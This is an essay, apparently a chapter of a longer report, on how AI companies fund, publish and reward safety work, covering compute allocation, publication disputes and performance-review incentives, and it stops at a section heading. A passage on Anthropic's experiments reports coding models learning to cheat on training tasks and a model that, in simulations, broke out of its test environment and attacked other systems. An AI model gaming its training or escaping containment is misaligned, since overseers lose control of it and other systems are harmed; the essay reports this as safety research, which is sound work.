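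Since the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI has made a vaguer promise, saying it was "investing significantly more" so that it could intervene faster when models misbehave, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026). Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued the company that November and blamed the break-in on a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". Figures for safety's share of compute and staff before and after the break-in would help test both statements.

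### Who should give up the chips

Extra compute for a safety team has to come from some other use. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model to compare taking it from customers with taking it from capability research. In the model, safety research builds up knowledge that makes later AI less dangerous. A regulator tries to minimise the risk of catastrophe while limiting how much service customers lose and how long any new capability can be delayed.

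A chip moved to safety research supports the same amount of work whether it comes from capability research or from serving customers. Taking it from capability research also delays new capabilities, which gives safety researchers more time to prepare for each one. But the world then spends longer at each level of danger, and customers wait longer for better models. Taking the chip from customers reduces their service somewhat now but doesn't change when new capabilities arrive.

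Where to take compute for safety work depends on how much customers stand to gain once the period of rapid progress ends. If they would gain a lot, delay would be a large loss, and Gan finds that taking the compute from customers loses less. If the gain is below a certain threshold, it makes sense to take some from capability research as well. In the baseline case, taking compute from customers early on cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% with a more optimistic starting estimate. The best rule tested that also takes compute from capability research lowers the probability by at most one more percentage point.

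These percentages depend on assumptions about how quickly compute turns into safety knowledge, which is very hard to measure, so they are not forecasts. The comparison between the two sources of compute is more useful. Gan's result suggests that a company could get much of the benefit by slightly reducing the compute it uses to serve customers, whereas people who want to slow AI down usually propose taking chips from capability research. The dispute would then be with the product team instead of the capabilities team, and the product team would have to explain slower answers or tighter usage limits to paying customers.

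The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed minimum shares of compute for customers and for transparent safety research. Gan finds that committing to a constant share before anyone knows how well safety research works has little downside, unless safety work also makes models more capable. In that case, a guaranteed share for safety speeds up the progress it was meant to make less dangerous.

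### What counts as safety work

That exception covers a lot of ordinary work. In 2023, OpenAI listed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, among current alignment methods. This training also makes a chatbot pleasant and useful enough to sell. Anthropic's repairs to its training environments also serve both safety and the product. Safety researchers treat a coding model's learning to cheat on its tasks as a warning sign, and fixing the environment also spares customers a defective product.

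Suppose a company has 100 units of research compute and uses 6 for work that only a safety team would want and 10 for work that improves both safety and the product (invented figures). Safety's share is 6% if the company excludes the shared work, 11% if it counts half of it, and 16% if it counts all of it. All three definitions are defensible, so a company can raise its published share considerably by switching definitions, without changing how it uses its compute.

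Monitoring creates the same difficulty. OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds about 20 units for every 100 units of research it covers, or about 17% of the new total. If OpenAI counts all the monitoring as safety, its safety share will look high even if it does no research into why models misbehave.

Safety staff are also hard to count. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* says that many of its goals require large efforts across many departments. Of the 150 engineers Anthropic moved, those who worked on reliability were presumably preventing outages as well as accidents. Counting only employees with "safety" in their job titles would leave out all of these engineers, but counting everyone who contributes to safety might include half the company.

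OpenAI has been vague about what counts as safety work. Altman told the New Yorker that the company would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects", according to Tech Brew. When the magazine asked to interview researchers working on existential safety, meaning the prevention of human extinction, a company representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing." One representative's confused reply is weak evidence about what researchers were doing, but a company with no agreed name for a kind of work will struggle to say how many people do it.

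The definition also affects whose work gets funded. Product managers will help argue for work that improves the product, but some safety work doesn't get that support. For example, Anthropic deliberately trained a large model on 80 flawed environments to see what it would learn, and in simulations the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. The experiment was valuable because it supported the company's suspicion that cheating in training leads to worse behaviour elsewhere. But nobody could sell the model, so a team that wants to run the next such experiment has to argue for it alone.

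A stricter count would include only work a company would not have done for commercial reasons. Staff would have to guess what the company would otherwise have done, and they would have an interest in the answer. Outsiders with access to the records could check a sample of computing jobs and ask who requested each one and why. Anthropic plans to let embedded evaluators from several organisations monitor measurements like these, with access similar to its own risk assessment teams'.

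## Disputes over what is researched and what may be published

A safety team with enough computing power still needs permission to research a question, and often needs separate permission to share the results outside the company. Executives control what is researched mainly by deciding which teams exist and what they work on. Permission to publish depends on a review in which other people at the company read the paper before it is released.

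### Future models or current ones

Long-range alignment researchers study how people could control models that don't exist yet. One standard problem is scalable oversight, or checking the work of a system that is better at the subject than its checkers. Tests of current models address simpler questions, such as whether the model about to launch will help someone write malware. They produce results in days or weeks, and executives need those results to decide on the launch. Long-range work may take years and turn out to concern the wrong sort of system.

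When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, he complained partly about this balance. He wanted the company to spend "much more of our bandwidth" on preparing for the next generations of models, according to Silicon Republic. He listed superalignment as a neglected subject, along with security, monitoring and societal impact, which matter for current models too.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman replied on X the next day. Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns* reprints their statement in full. They wrote that there was "no proven playbook" for reaching AGI, which OpenAI defines as AI that can do most economically valuable work. They called for a tight feedback loop and rigorous testing, and said that "empirical understanding can help inform the way forward". Kahn took this to mean that they would put much more emphasis on testing models in development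 than on theories about future models. Altman and Brockman didn't rank the two in their statement. They promised safety research "targeting different timescales" and named scalable oversight among the hard problems.

Publicly, Leike and his former bosses wanted many of the same things. They disagreed about how much of each, and the reply contains no amounts, teams or dates. OpenAI had just disbanded the Superalignment team and said that other research efforts would absorb its work, Quartz reported. Daniel Kokotajlo said in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) that only about 16 of some 30 people working on AGI safety remained by that August, and that some of them had moved to teams where they could continue similar projects. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company was proud of its record and believed in its "scientific approach to addressing risk".

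The best argument for working on current models is that researchers can see when their methods fail. Some prominent scientists also thought the long-range problem could wait. Goldman reports that Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun believed the threat to humanity was overhyped and AGI was decades away.

A test for next month's launch will always look more urgent than a question about models five years off, so a company that sets priorities one launch at a time may never get to the longer-term question. If AI improves faster than expected, it will be too late to start that research. Colleagues who disagree about priorities therefore often also disagree about how soon much stronger models will arrive and how much of what researchers learn on today's models will still apply to them.

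### FAIR and AlphaFold

Long-range research can lose out to products even when it is unrelated to safety. Small teams at FAIR, Meta's fundamental research lab, could once try ideas that might not work. In May 2025, CNBC reported on the lab's decline, based on accounts from current and former employees.

Meta began laying off 21,000 people in late 2022 and, as part of the cuts, told FAIR's researchers to work more closely with product teams. After ChatGPT's success, executives became convinced that large language models mattered most. Projects unrelated to the core business, such as using AI to improve drug therapies, lost support. Chris Cox, the chief product officer, began overseeing FAIR in 2024, and the product-focused GenAI group took more of its chips and staff. In early 2025 Meta eliminated the job of Kim Hazelwood, a director who helped oversee the unit that managed FAIR's computing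 resources.

FAIR's head, Joelle Pineau, announced in April 2025 that she was leaving. She told CNBC that Meta still gave "strong support for exploratory research" and that the timing was personal. Her successor, Rob Fergus, called the commitment to long-term research "unwavering". Neither side gave figures for FAIR's chips or headcount, which would have tested the claim better than either side's statements. This account describes the lab as of May 2025.

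FAIR's defenders had a commercial argument that alignment researchers usually lack. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised Meta with a model that DeepSeek said was as capable as American ones and far cheaper to train. Former employees said Meta quickly copied some of DeepSeek's techniques, and that some staff feared Meta had become worse at making such discoveries itself. A product manager can understand that as lost business, whereas neglecting a safety problem that won't arise for years doesn't hurt the product team this year.

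Google DeepMind has also moved researchers towards its main product. The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic* describes the break-up of the group whose protein-structure prediction system earned a Nobel Prize. DeepMind reassigned most of the original authors, some to projects built on its Gemini models, and nearly a quarter of the full-time authors left the company. Pushmeet Kohli, a vice president of research, said that a strategy of pursuing one grand challenge at a time "has evolved". Randolph, in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*, reports that outside scientists aren't alarmed, because AlphaFold had largely achieved its purpose and others were already building on it. That is a good reason to close a project, but OpenAI couldn't have given it for closing Superalignment, which was less than a year into its planned four.

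In August 2026, DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis handed daily management of the lab to Koray Kavukcuoglu, who reports directly to Google's chief executive, according to Fortune (2026). Google says Hassabis will focus on science and long-term strategy. He therefore remains a prominent advocate for long-range research at Google, but he no longer manages the people and budgets it depends on.

### Safety research that improves the product

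Some people who worry about AI object to safety research that also makes models more useful. They argue that this research helps an AI company sell more, so the company invests more and reaches dangerous capabilities sooner.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the usual example of safety research that also improved products. In his farewell posts, quoted in NDTV's *OpenAI Executive Jan Leike Resigns, Cites Safety Concerns, Sam Altman Responds*, Leike credited his alignment team with InstructGPT, which he called the first large language model trained this way. OpenAI reported in 2022 that people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. By that measure, the training improved the answers more than making the model over 100 times bigger. OpenAI then used much the same method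 for ChatGPT, whose success hurried Google into releasing Bard.

How much blame the method deserves depends on what would have happened if alignment researchers hadn't developed it. Engineers who wanted a better chatbot had good reason to try training on users' preferences. If they would have done so a year later, the alignment researchers sped up progress by at most a year. The method also gave companies a way to train models to refuse harmful requests. Goldman notes that some of the most effective techniques for stopping current models from writing malware or explaining how to make bioweapons came from people working on AGI safety.

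Defenders of this research also reply that some safety methods can't be tested on weak models. In the Superalignment team's experiments of December 2023, GPT-2 supervised the much stronger GPT-4, standing in for humans supervising an AI smarter than themselves. The researchers wanted to know whether the stronger model would merely copy its supervisor's mistakes, which they couldn't have studied with two equally weak models.

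This reply justifies giving safety researchers access to strong models, but not building a stronger model than anyone else has, since many experiments would work just as well on a model already on sale. It also applies better to some projects than others. A test that measures whether a model can build a weapon will usually do less to improve the product than a new training method, though engineers can also use a test as a training target.

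The worry about side effects also affects what gets published. If a safety method makes models more capable, a paper describing it helps every competitor, including the careless ones. A researcher who fears an AI race may therefore want to keep the paper in-house, and so may a manager who fears that the company will fall behind.

### Who decides what leaves the company

Companies have other legitimate reasons to review papers. A paper may reveal a trade secret, expose a flaw to attackers before engineers have fixed it, or be wrong. But a reviewer who can block a paper for those reasons can also block one because it embarrasses the company, and outsiders rarely see enough to tell which reason applied.

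The best-known dispute of this kind began in 2020, when Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, wrote a paper with colleagues inside and outside the company on the risks of large language models, including their energy use and the biases they learn from web text. Google managers told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google's employees. She set conditions for staying, and Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. Gebru says that Google fired her. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, told staff that the paper had been submitted a day before its deadline, when reviewers needed two weeks, and that it ignored relevant research. Members of Gebru's team disputed that Google normally enforced the two-week rule. The paper came out the following year, and the dispute brought it far more attention.

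Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024 on much better terms. His own account is milder than later press reports, which grouped him with employees the company had allegedly silenced. He wrote in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that OpenAI was so high-profile, and its outputs "reviewed from so many different angles", that he found it hard to publish on everything he cared about. He considered some constraints reasonable and had helped write several versions of the company's policy, but the constraints had "become too much" for him. He also wanted to be less biased, and felt he had already told executives and the board much of what he had to say. He declined to rank these reasons. OpenAI publicly supported his move to independent research. It also split up the AGI Readiness team he had led, moving its economists under the new chief economist and the others to various teams.

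Reports from April 2025 describe a more formal system at Google DeepMind. The Financial Times, citing seven current and former scientists, said that DeepMind had tightened its vetting of papers. *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) summarises the new rules, which include a six-month embargo on certain papers and several required approvals. According to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers said DeepMind had held back work showing that Google's models performed worse than others and work exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Competition with OpenAI can't easily explain why DeepMind would hold back the work on OpenAI's weaknesses, but the company may have wanted to avoid a public quarrel.

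DeepMind defended the rules without denying them, saying it remained committed to advancing research while balancing strategic and competitive interests. A six-month delay matters more for a paper about a fault in a chatbot than for one on protein folding, because in that time the company may replace the model, after millions of people have used it.

### The economists at OpenAI

OpenAI's economists study how AI affects work and wages, and bad news on that subject could hurt the company with customers and governments. Tom Cunningham left the team in September 2025. In a farewell message to colleagues, he described a tension between serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), which draws on a WIRED investigation. Four sources told WIRED that at least two economists had left over the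 issue, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth*. They also said OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing findings such as job losses.

Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, responded in an internal message that he did not want the company to avoid hard subjects, but that OpenAI was "an actor in the world" as well as a research institution and had to take responsibility for outcomes. He wanted it to build solutions as well as publish on problems. However, an economist can measure job losses without knowing how to prevent them, so a study could be delayed for a long time if it had to wait for a solution.

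Rob Friedlander, a spokesman, denied that OpenAI suppressed research and said it had expanded its economic work since hiring its chief economist, Aaron Chatterji. Both accounts could be true, because a team can publish more papers while holding back the pessimistic ones. The most direct evidence would be a list of studies that OpenAI's economists finished but could not release, and nobody has published one. According to METR's *Tom Cunningham*, Cunningham co-authored research on how people use ChatGPT, which suggests he did not regard all of the team's published work as propaganda.

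Reporting lines are easier to establish than the reasons a paper stalled. Chatterji reports to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs and a veteran of political damage control, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*. A year earlier, Kokotajlo had complained that communications and lobbying staff had a growing say over what safety researchers could publish.

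Google planned a similar arrangement in August 2026. It would move about 90 people who assess AI's risks out of DeepMind and into global affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, which cites The Wall Street Journal. Their work included testing models for chemical, biological and nuclear risks and studying chatbots' psychological effects. Some of them worried that the move would harm that work. The move would free them from managers who have to release the next Gemini model, but their new division has to persuade governments that Google's models are safe, so it would also have reasons to dislike bad results.

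### What publication rules do to a researcher's standing

A safety researcher who can publish has some leverage over a product team. Executives know that customers, journalists and regulators will read the finding, so they have to prepare an answer. If communications staff block the paper, the finding becomes an internal document that a busy executive may put off reading. The researcher also loses criticism and recognition from outside experts, which can hurt their chances of promotion.

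Researchers learn from refusals which topics to avoid. An economist who has had two papers on job losses blocked may propose a study of time saved instead, which reviewers would have no reason to block. Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish about the risks of AGI. If he is right, OpenAI's publication rules also influenced which questions its staff chose to study, and counting rejected papers would understate the rules' effect.

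Even honest researchers lose credibility outside the company. Brundage wrote that people are right to question policy ideas from industry because of the financial conflicts of interest, and that working at OpenAI affected how others took his statements.

An example with invented numbers shows how much selective publication can weaken a reassuring study. Suppose a feature has a 50% chance of being harmful, and each study of it reaches the correct conclusion 80% of the time. If a company runs one study and would publish it either way, a reassuring result lowers a reader's estimate of the chance of harm to 20%. If the company instead runs five independent studies and publishes one reassuring result if it has any, a harmful feature would produce at least one such result 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵), and a harmless one almost always would. The same published paper should then lower the estimate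 only to about 40%. The paper's author may have done nothing wrong, but readers can't tell whether the company published selectively.

A company could restore some of that trust by announcing a study, and promising to publish it, before anyone knows the result. It could still delay publishing details that would help attackers or competitors. Executives would have to accept in advance that some papers will hurt sales, which is presumably why they prefer to decide case by case.

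Researchers can also regain credibility by leaving, as Brundage did and as Cunningham did when he joined METR. But Brundage expected to lose access to some information about the most advanced systems, and thought policy research suited outsiders better than safety and security work did. In June 2026, OpenAI (2026) launched an Economic Research Exchange to support selected outside researchers studying AI's economic effects. The program could give them access to evidence without employing them, but readers will have the same reason to discount their findings unless the researchers are free to publish results OpenAI dislikes.

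## Performance reviews, promotion and work that leaves no trace

A paper that the company won't publish can still help its author's career if the managers who decide on raises and promotions value the work. Large technology companies typically make these decisions once or twice a year, after comparing employees who do quite different jobs. An engineer who launched a feature can cite usage figures, while a colleague who prevented an accident has to persuade people that it would have happened.

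### How a review works

Performance reviews differ between companies, but they usually start with an employee and a manager agreeing on goals for the coming months. They often write these as "objectives and key results", or OKRs, which pair each aim with numbers for judging whether the employee achieved it. At the end of the period, colleagues assess the employee's work and the manager proposes a rating. Managers from several teams then compare their proposed ratings in a meeting called calibration, so that a lenient manager can't give everyone top marks. For a promotion, someone also writes a case that the employee already works at the level above, and more senior staff accept or reject it.

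Suppose two equally good engineers go through this process. One adds a voice feature to a chatbot, and the other builds a monitor that searches the chatbot's conversations for misuse. The feature engineer can easily write goals, such as launching by June and reaching a million users by December. The monitoring engineer can also promise to finish by June, but nobody knows how much harm the monitor will prevent, which is the number that matters. If she promises to catch 500 cases of abuse and users behave well, she will miss her goal. The following year she may spend most of her time keeping the monitor accurate as the chatbot changes, with nothing new to announce.

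The colleagues who know her work best may include people she has delayed. If she held up the voice feature for two weeks because she found a gap in it, its engineers may have missed a goal of their own. Even without any ill will, they might write that she was slow to respond or hard to work with, because that was their experience. She also knows in advance who will assess her, which gives her a reason to raise the next objection more gently or keep it to herself.

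In a calibration meeting, a safety engineer's manager has a few minutes to explain a risk that most of the others haven't thought about, while a feature engineer's manager can show a graph. Promotion cases have the same problem, because the engineers behind a launch can all cite its name, its date and often a number. Calvin French-Owen, who helped launch OpenAI's coding agent Codex in 2025, calculated that it had produced about 78,000 public pull requests (proposed changes to code) per engineer on the team in its first 53 days. He wasn't sure that he had ever worked on anything so impactful. An engineer who stopped Codex from damaging customers' code would have no comparable figure to cite.

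Some safety work does well in reviews because a researcher can point to a result, such as a new evaluation, a serious flaw found before launch or a method that other teams have adopted. Maintenance does worse, as does early advice that leads a product team to drop a bad idea before building it.

### What a quiet year proves

A manager can't simply reward the safety engineers whose products had no accidents, because an accident-free record is weak evidence of skill. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of a serious accident in a year is 10% with a poor safety engineer and 5% with a good one, and that the manager initially thinks an engineer is equally likely to be either. After a year without an accident, the probability that the engineer is good rises to only 51%. After ten such years it would be 63%. An accident in the first year would lower it to 33%, a larger change than ten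 years without one would produce.

If an accident would cost $1 billion, the good engineer in this example saves the company or the public an average of $50 million a year. But she has a 40% chance of at least one accident in ten years, and if she has one, her record will look worse than that of a poor engineer who was lucky. A manager who judges by results will therefore often reward the wrong person, even if the manager cares about safety and doesn't want to hurry anyone.

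### When only one task pays

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) examines jobs in which an employer can measure one part of the work much better than another. Pay motivates effort, but it also directs effort towards whatever the employer measures. For example, teachers paid according to their students' test scores may put more work into basic skills and less into curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests don't measure well.

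A small case shows how strong this effect can be. Let s be the effort an employee puts into shipping products and h the effort she puts into safety. The company pays 10 for each unit of shipping and 2 for each unit of safety. Her effort costs her (s + h)²/2, so each further unit is more tiring than the last. She chooses s and h to make the following as large as possible:

10s + 2h − (s + h)²/2

The marginal cost of her effort equals her total effort so far, s + h. She keeps working until that cost reaches her pay per unit, so at a rate of 10 she stops at 10 units. Safety work would tire her just as much and earn her 8 less per unit, so she puts all 10 units into shipping. She earns 100, or 50 after subtracting the cost of her effort. Moving three units to safety would cut her pay to 76.

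| Pay per unit of shipping | Pay per unit of safety | What the employee does |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 10 units of shipping, no safety |
| 10 | 9 | 10 units of shipping, no safety |
| 10 | 10 | 10 units, divided however the company asks |
| 2 | 2 | 2 units, divided however the company asks |
| 10 | 11 | 11 units of safety, no shipping |

Raising the safety rate from 2 to 9 changes nothing, because shipping still pays more. When the rates are equal, the employee earns the same however she divides her time, so a manager can ask her for seven units of shipping and three of safety. In a real company, "pay" would include the chance of promotion, and few people respond this sharply. But the example explains why a company can add safety to its review form without changing what people do.

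A company may set unequal rates even if it values both tasks equally. For tasks that don't compete for an employee's time, Holmstrom and Milgrom derive the best rate for each one:

rate = b / (1 + r × c × v)

Here b is the value to the company of an extra unit of effort, r is how much the employee dislikes uncertain pay, c is how fast effort becomes more tiring, and v is the variance, or noise, of the measurement. Noisy measurement makes pay depend partly on luck, so the company lowers the rate. Suppose b is 10 for both tasks, and r and c are 1. If the company can measure shipping perfectly, v is 0 and the rate is 10. If v is 4 for safety, the rate is 10 / (1 + 4) = 2. These are the rates in the example, and a company could arrive at them without anyone deciding that safety mattered less. But it is a mistake to use this formula for tasks that compete for the same person's time.

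When a company can't measure safety work, it can't pay a bonus for it, so it can only balance the incentives for the two tasks by paying less for shipping. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the best contract can then be a fixed wage with no bonus, provided people are willing to do some work without one. Suppose an employee will happily do 6 units of work for her salary and only effort beyond that is a burden, so her cost of effort is (s + h − 6)²/2, where s and h are the units she does of each task. On a fixed wage, she will do 3 units of each if her manager asks. With a bonus of 10 per unit of shipping, she will do 16 units, all of them shipping. Suppose also that the product is worth s × h to the company, since it is worthless if it is unsafe or doesn't work. The fixed wage then produces a value of 9, and the bonus produces 0.

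Employers in other industries seem to weaken bonuses when they can measure only part of a job. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research on the electronics industry, which found that difficulty measuring an individual's sales best predicted that a company would employ its own salespeople instead of using independent agents. In fast food, franchise owners kept at least 90% of their sales revenue after royalties, while managers of very similar company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit bonus for sales or profit. None of this research tested whether weaker bonuses make products safer.

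Rewarding people for shipping does less harm to safety work when that work makes shipping easier. A good set of automatic tests lets a product team release changes faster, so the reward also encourages people to write tests. The conflict is sharpest over work that takes the product team's time without helping it ship, such as a study of emotional dependence that might lead to fewer people using the chatbot.

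Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that an employer should put the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another, with stronger bonuses for the measurable job. This is an argument for a separate safety team, and against Musk's view that safety should be everyone's job. If an engineer must do both kinds of work, a bonus for launching products will lead her to neglect safety. But the workers in their analysis don't assess each other or delay each other's projects. At an AI company, separating the jobs can turn one engineer's choice about how to spend her time into a dispute between two employees, one of whom has a large bonus at stake.

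### Credit for the rescue

Firms often reward people who deal with danger, but they tend to do it late. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) draws on more than a dozen case studies in industries including cars, semiconductors, chemicals and telecommunications. Its title comes from a remark by an engineer at a car company. Repenning and Sterman observed the firms over about a decade, interviewed participants and simulated what they saw.

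Managers who need more output can ask people to work harder or give them time to improve how they work. Improvement takes months or years to pay off and lowers output in the meantime. Under pressure, people skip maintenance, training and documentation. Output rises at once, and the damage appears later, when machines fail or old software needs fixing. By then everyone is further behind, so they skip more maintenance. Repenning and Sterman call this the "capability trap".

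Managers can misread the early gains from putting pressure on staff. In one example, a manager demands the equivalent of six more hours of work per person per week. Employees find two hours by cutting breaks and web-surfing and take the other four from training and improvement. The manager sees only that output has risen by six hours' worth, concludes that the staff had been slacking, and overestimates the benefit of pressure threefold. When output later falls, the manager already has evidence that pressure works and applies more of it.

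Promotions then make the habit permanent, because a firm that comes to depend on emergency repairs promotes the people who rescue troubled projects, and they tend to favour others like themselves. One project leader told Repenning and Sterman that the company's culture "rewards the heroes", and that this was how the leader had risen. Employees also learned to hide problems. Engineers at one company called their weekly progress meeting the "liars' club", because everyone hid defects, hoping someone else would have to admit to one first.

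An AI company could fall into the same trap with its evaluations. If testers spend every week on the next launch, they won't have time to replace tests that have become too easy for new models, and the following launch will depend on weaker tests. Anthropic's backlog of unvetted training environments in 2026 looks similar. The people who cleared the backlog can cite that work in a promotion case. Someone who had prevented it by successfully arguing for a slower pace a year earlier would have had no such visible achievement to cite.

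Repenning and Sterman base their claim that most organisations reward last-minute problem-solving over prevention on interviews and their own judgement. They did not count promotions or compare the careers of people who prevented crises with those of people who solved them, and none of their cases is an AI company. The claim is still plausible for AI companies, because managers can watch someone solve a crisis but have to infer prevention from many years without one.

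### What employees report

More direct evidence comes from research on responsible AI (RAI), the industry's name for work on fairness, transparency, privacy and safety in AI products. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2021) draws on interviews conducted in late 2019 with 26 people at 19 organisations, who all did some of this work in roles ranging from engineering to law. Eleven did it as volunteers on top of their official jobs, and one interviewee said that many volunteers had trouble fitting it into their performance evaluations. In several cases, a company created a full-time team only after volunteers found possible bias in a model about to go into use.

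Interviewees most often said their employers measured them on work that brought in revenue. Those on product teams often had to report their results in standard measures such as clicks, new users or the rate at which customers left, even when these had little to do with the harm they were trying to prevent. Some argued instead that fixing a problem before launch is much cheaper than fixing it afterwards. That argument can work in a budget meeting, but it applies only to harms that would eventually cost the company money.

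The interviewees also described incentives that rewarded complex technical solutions whether or not anyone needed them. An engineer who removes a risk by deleting a feature may therefore get less credit than one who keeps the feature and builds an elaborate filter around it.

Rakova and colleagues recruited some participants through other participants' recommendations and didn't interview people in ordinary product jobs for comparison, so they can't show that RAI staff fare worse in reviews than their colleagues do. Their interviews also predate ChatGPT. Since then, the largest AI companies have built full-time safety teams, and the field has become more of a profession. In *What does it mean to be a responsible AI practitioner*, Rismani and Moon (2023) analysed 79 job advertisements from 2020 to 2022 and interviewed 14 people in such jobs. They identified seven distinct occupations, including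 engineer, policy analyst and two kinds of researcher. People officially employed to do this work don't have to explain why they did it, as volunteers do, but they still have to show what it achieved.

Product managers describe the same incentives from the product side. In *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 of them in the United States, mostly at technology companies, and surveyed 303 people in product jobs in several countries. About 37% of those surveyed named a lack of incentives as an obstacle to using generative AI responsibly, and 77% said it was unclear what responsibility meant. Without a clear definition of responsible use, managers can't set fair goals for it in performance reviews.

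One interviewee, identified as Jae, said that "promotions and rewards are very tied to shipping stuff". The full remark is as much a complaint about safety reviews as about bonuses. Jae was worried about everyone shipping AI products that nobody could audit, but also described being unable to get promoted because of a blocked launch. Jae said that stopping people without telling them how to proceed is a disaster for the company. A safety engineer who blocks a launch and offers no way forward can thus prevent a colleague's promotion, and that colleague may well be asked to assess the engineer's work.

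The evidence is limited because participants reported on their own behaviour, only about half of those surveyed were mainly product managers, and many worked in manufacturing, retail or finance. Google funded the research, and a large technology company circulated the call for interviewees, though with an assurance that it would not see the data. Jae's remark is one person's account, but several other interviewees described a conflict between shipping quickly and avoiding harm later.

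The most detailed account from a leading AI lab is *Reflections on OpenAI* (French-Owen, 2025), written by someone who worked there for just over a year. It says OpenAI had historically promoted leaders mainly for having good ideas and carrying them out, and that skill at internal politics mattered less than elsewhere. In principle, that would help a safety researcher with a good idea. But it also says researchers choose problems that intrigue them, and that a problem people consider boring or solved "probably won't get worked on". Researchers are likely to see keeping a monitor accurate for three years as that kind of problem.

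French-Owen thinks outsiders underestimate OpenAI's safety effort. He says many people worked on it, mostly on practical risks such as abuse, self-harm and bioweapons. He also says that most of this work goes unpublished and that OpenAI should release more of it. Colleagues can still see unpublished work, so it may count in an internal review. But it counts for much less with other employers, and someone who can't show a rival company what they have done has less leverage when asking for a raise.

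His account is favourable to OpenAI, a company he liked, and he worked on a product that launched seven weeks after its engineers wrote the first code. His description of how the company promotes people is also a personal impression. OpenAI's written promotion criteria would be stronger evidence, and its promotion rates for safety and product staff at the same level would be better still.

### Changing what counts

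In May 2024, after a US government review board criticised its security culture, Microsoft said that part of its senior leaders' pay would depend on progress with its security plans. That August it told employees that security would count in everyone's performance review. The change applies to product staff as well as security specialists, so a product manager who accepts a delay for security reasons should be able to cite that decision in their review.

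Such a rule is easy to satisfy without serving its purpose. If every employee writes a paragraph about security, managers will start to skip it and go back to comparing launches. Executives can meet milestones they helped choose, and a team that earns credit for each flaw it fixes may split one repair into five. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in South Carolina who gave her students the answers to a state test to improve her rating.

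The rule's effect would also be hard to measure. Serious breaches are rare and depend partly on how hard attackers try, so a quiet year at Microsoft is weak evidence, like a quiet year for the monitoring engineer. A company could learn more by introducing the rule in some divisions before others and having outside testers attack both groups' systems. This approach suits security better than most safety work, because testers can try to break into a system right away, while finding out whether a chatbot makes its users lonelier takes longer.

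Smith and colleagues provide some evidence that incentives matter. Survey respondents who reported clear incentives were more likely to say that they carried out audits, tests for bias and adversarial tests, which deliberately try to make a system misbehave. The survey found no statistically significant link between incentives and protecting private data or documenting how a system works, which one person can do with little effort. This fits the idea that people will do small tasks unprompted but need the company's backing for larger ones. With 303 respondents, though, the survey could easily have missed a modest effect on the smaller tasks. Employers that take AI risks seriously may also both reward audits and fund them, in which case the reward might not be what gets the audits done.

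Leadership commitment, written principles and formal policies were linked to all eight practices in the survey. The strongest link was between having a policy on generative AI and doing adversarial testing, with an odds ratio of about 14. If 10% of people without a policy did such testing, that ratio would correspond to about 61% of people with one, or roughly six times the share rather than 14 times.

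Companies can also give credit for near misses, events that could have caused harm but didn't. These happen more often than accidents, so they give managers more to judge by, and rewarding people for reporting them could counter the secrecy that Repenning and Sterman found. But it could also make heroes of people who catch problems they should have prevented. If one team fixes a fault in the design stage and has no near misses, while another leaves it in and catches it 12 times, counting reports would give the careless team more credit. Managers would do better to reward reporting a problem once, and give more credit for a repair that stops it from coming back.

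A separate promotion track for safety staff would let people who understand the work judge it, and the monitoring engineer's work would not be compared with a colleague's million new users. Such a track could still have the same faults as the ordinary one. A committee of researchers may prefer a clever new method to three years of careful maintenance, or an alarming discovery to a reassuring one. Executives may also give safety staff senior titles without giving them more say over launches. A company could not detect this from promotion rates alone, so it would also need to check whether its senior safety staff ever change a decision.

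Colleagues' assessments are easier to improve. A company could ask the product team specific questions about an objection, such as whether it came early, was clear and offered a way to proceed. Jae's complaint would then count against an engineer who simply says no, but not against one who argues well for a delay. Someone outside the delayed team could judge whether the risk was real.

Managers could also ask safety staff to write down forecasts before each launch. If an engineer gives 50 possible faults a 20% chance each, about 10 should appear if her estimates are right, though chance would typically shift that number by about three. After a year, her manager would learn far more about her judgement from these forecasts than from the absence of an accident. She could improve her score by choosing easy questions, so somebody else would have to choose them. And when the company changes the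 product because of her warning, nobody can test her forecast about the original version, so the record omits her most useful advice.

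## Safety work as a cost and as part of the product

Executives decide how many safety engineers a company employs when they set its budget. Accountants usually treat a safety team as a cost centre, a unit that spends money without earning any. Companies keep other cost centres, such as legal and payroll, so the label doesn't mean a safety team will be cut, but it does mean that the team's head has to justify a budget differently from a product manager.

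### How a cost centre competes for money

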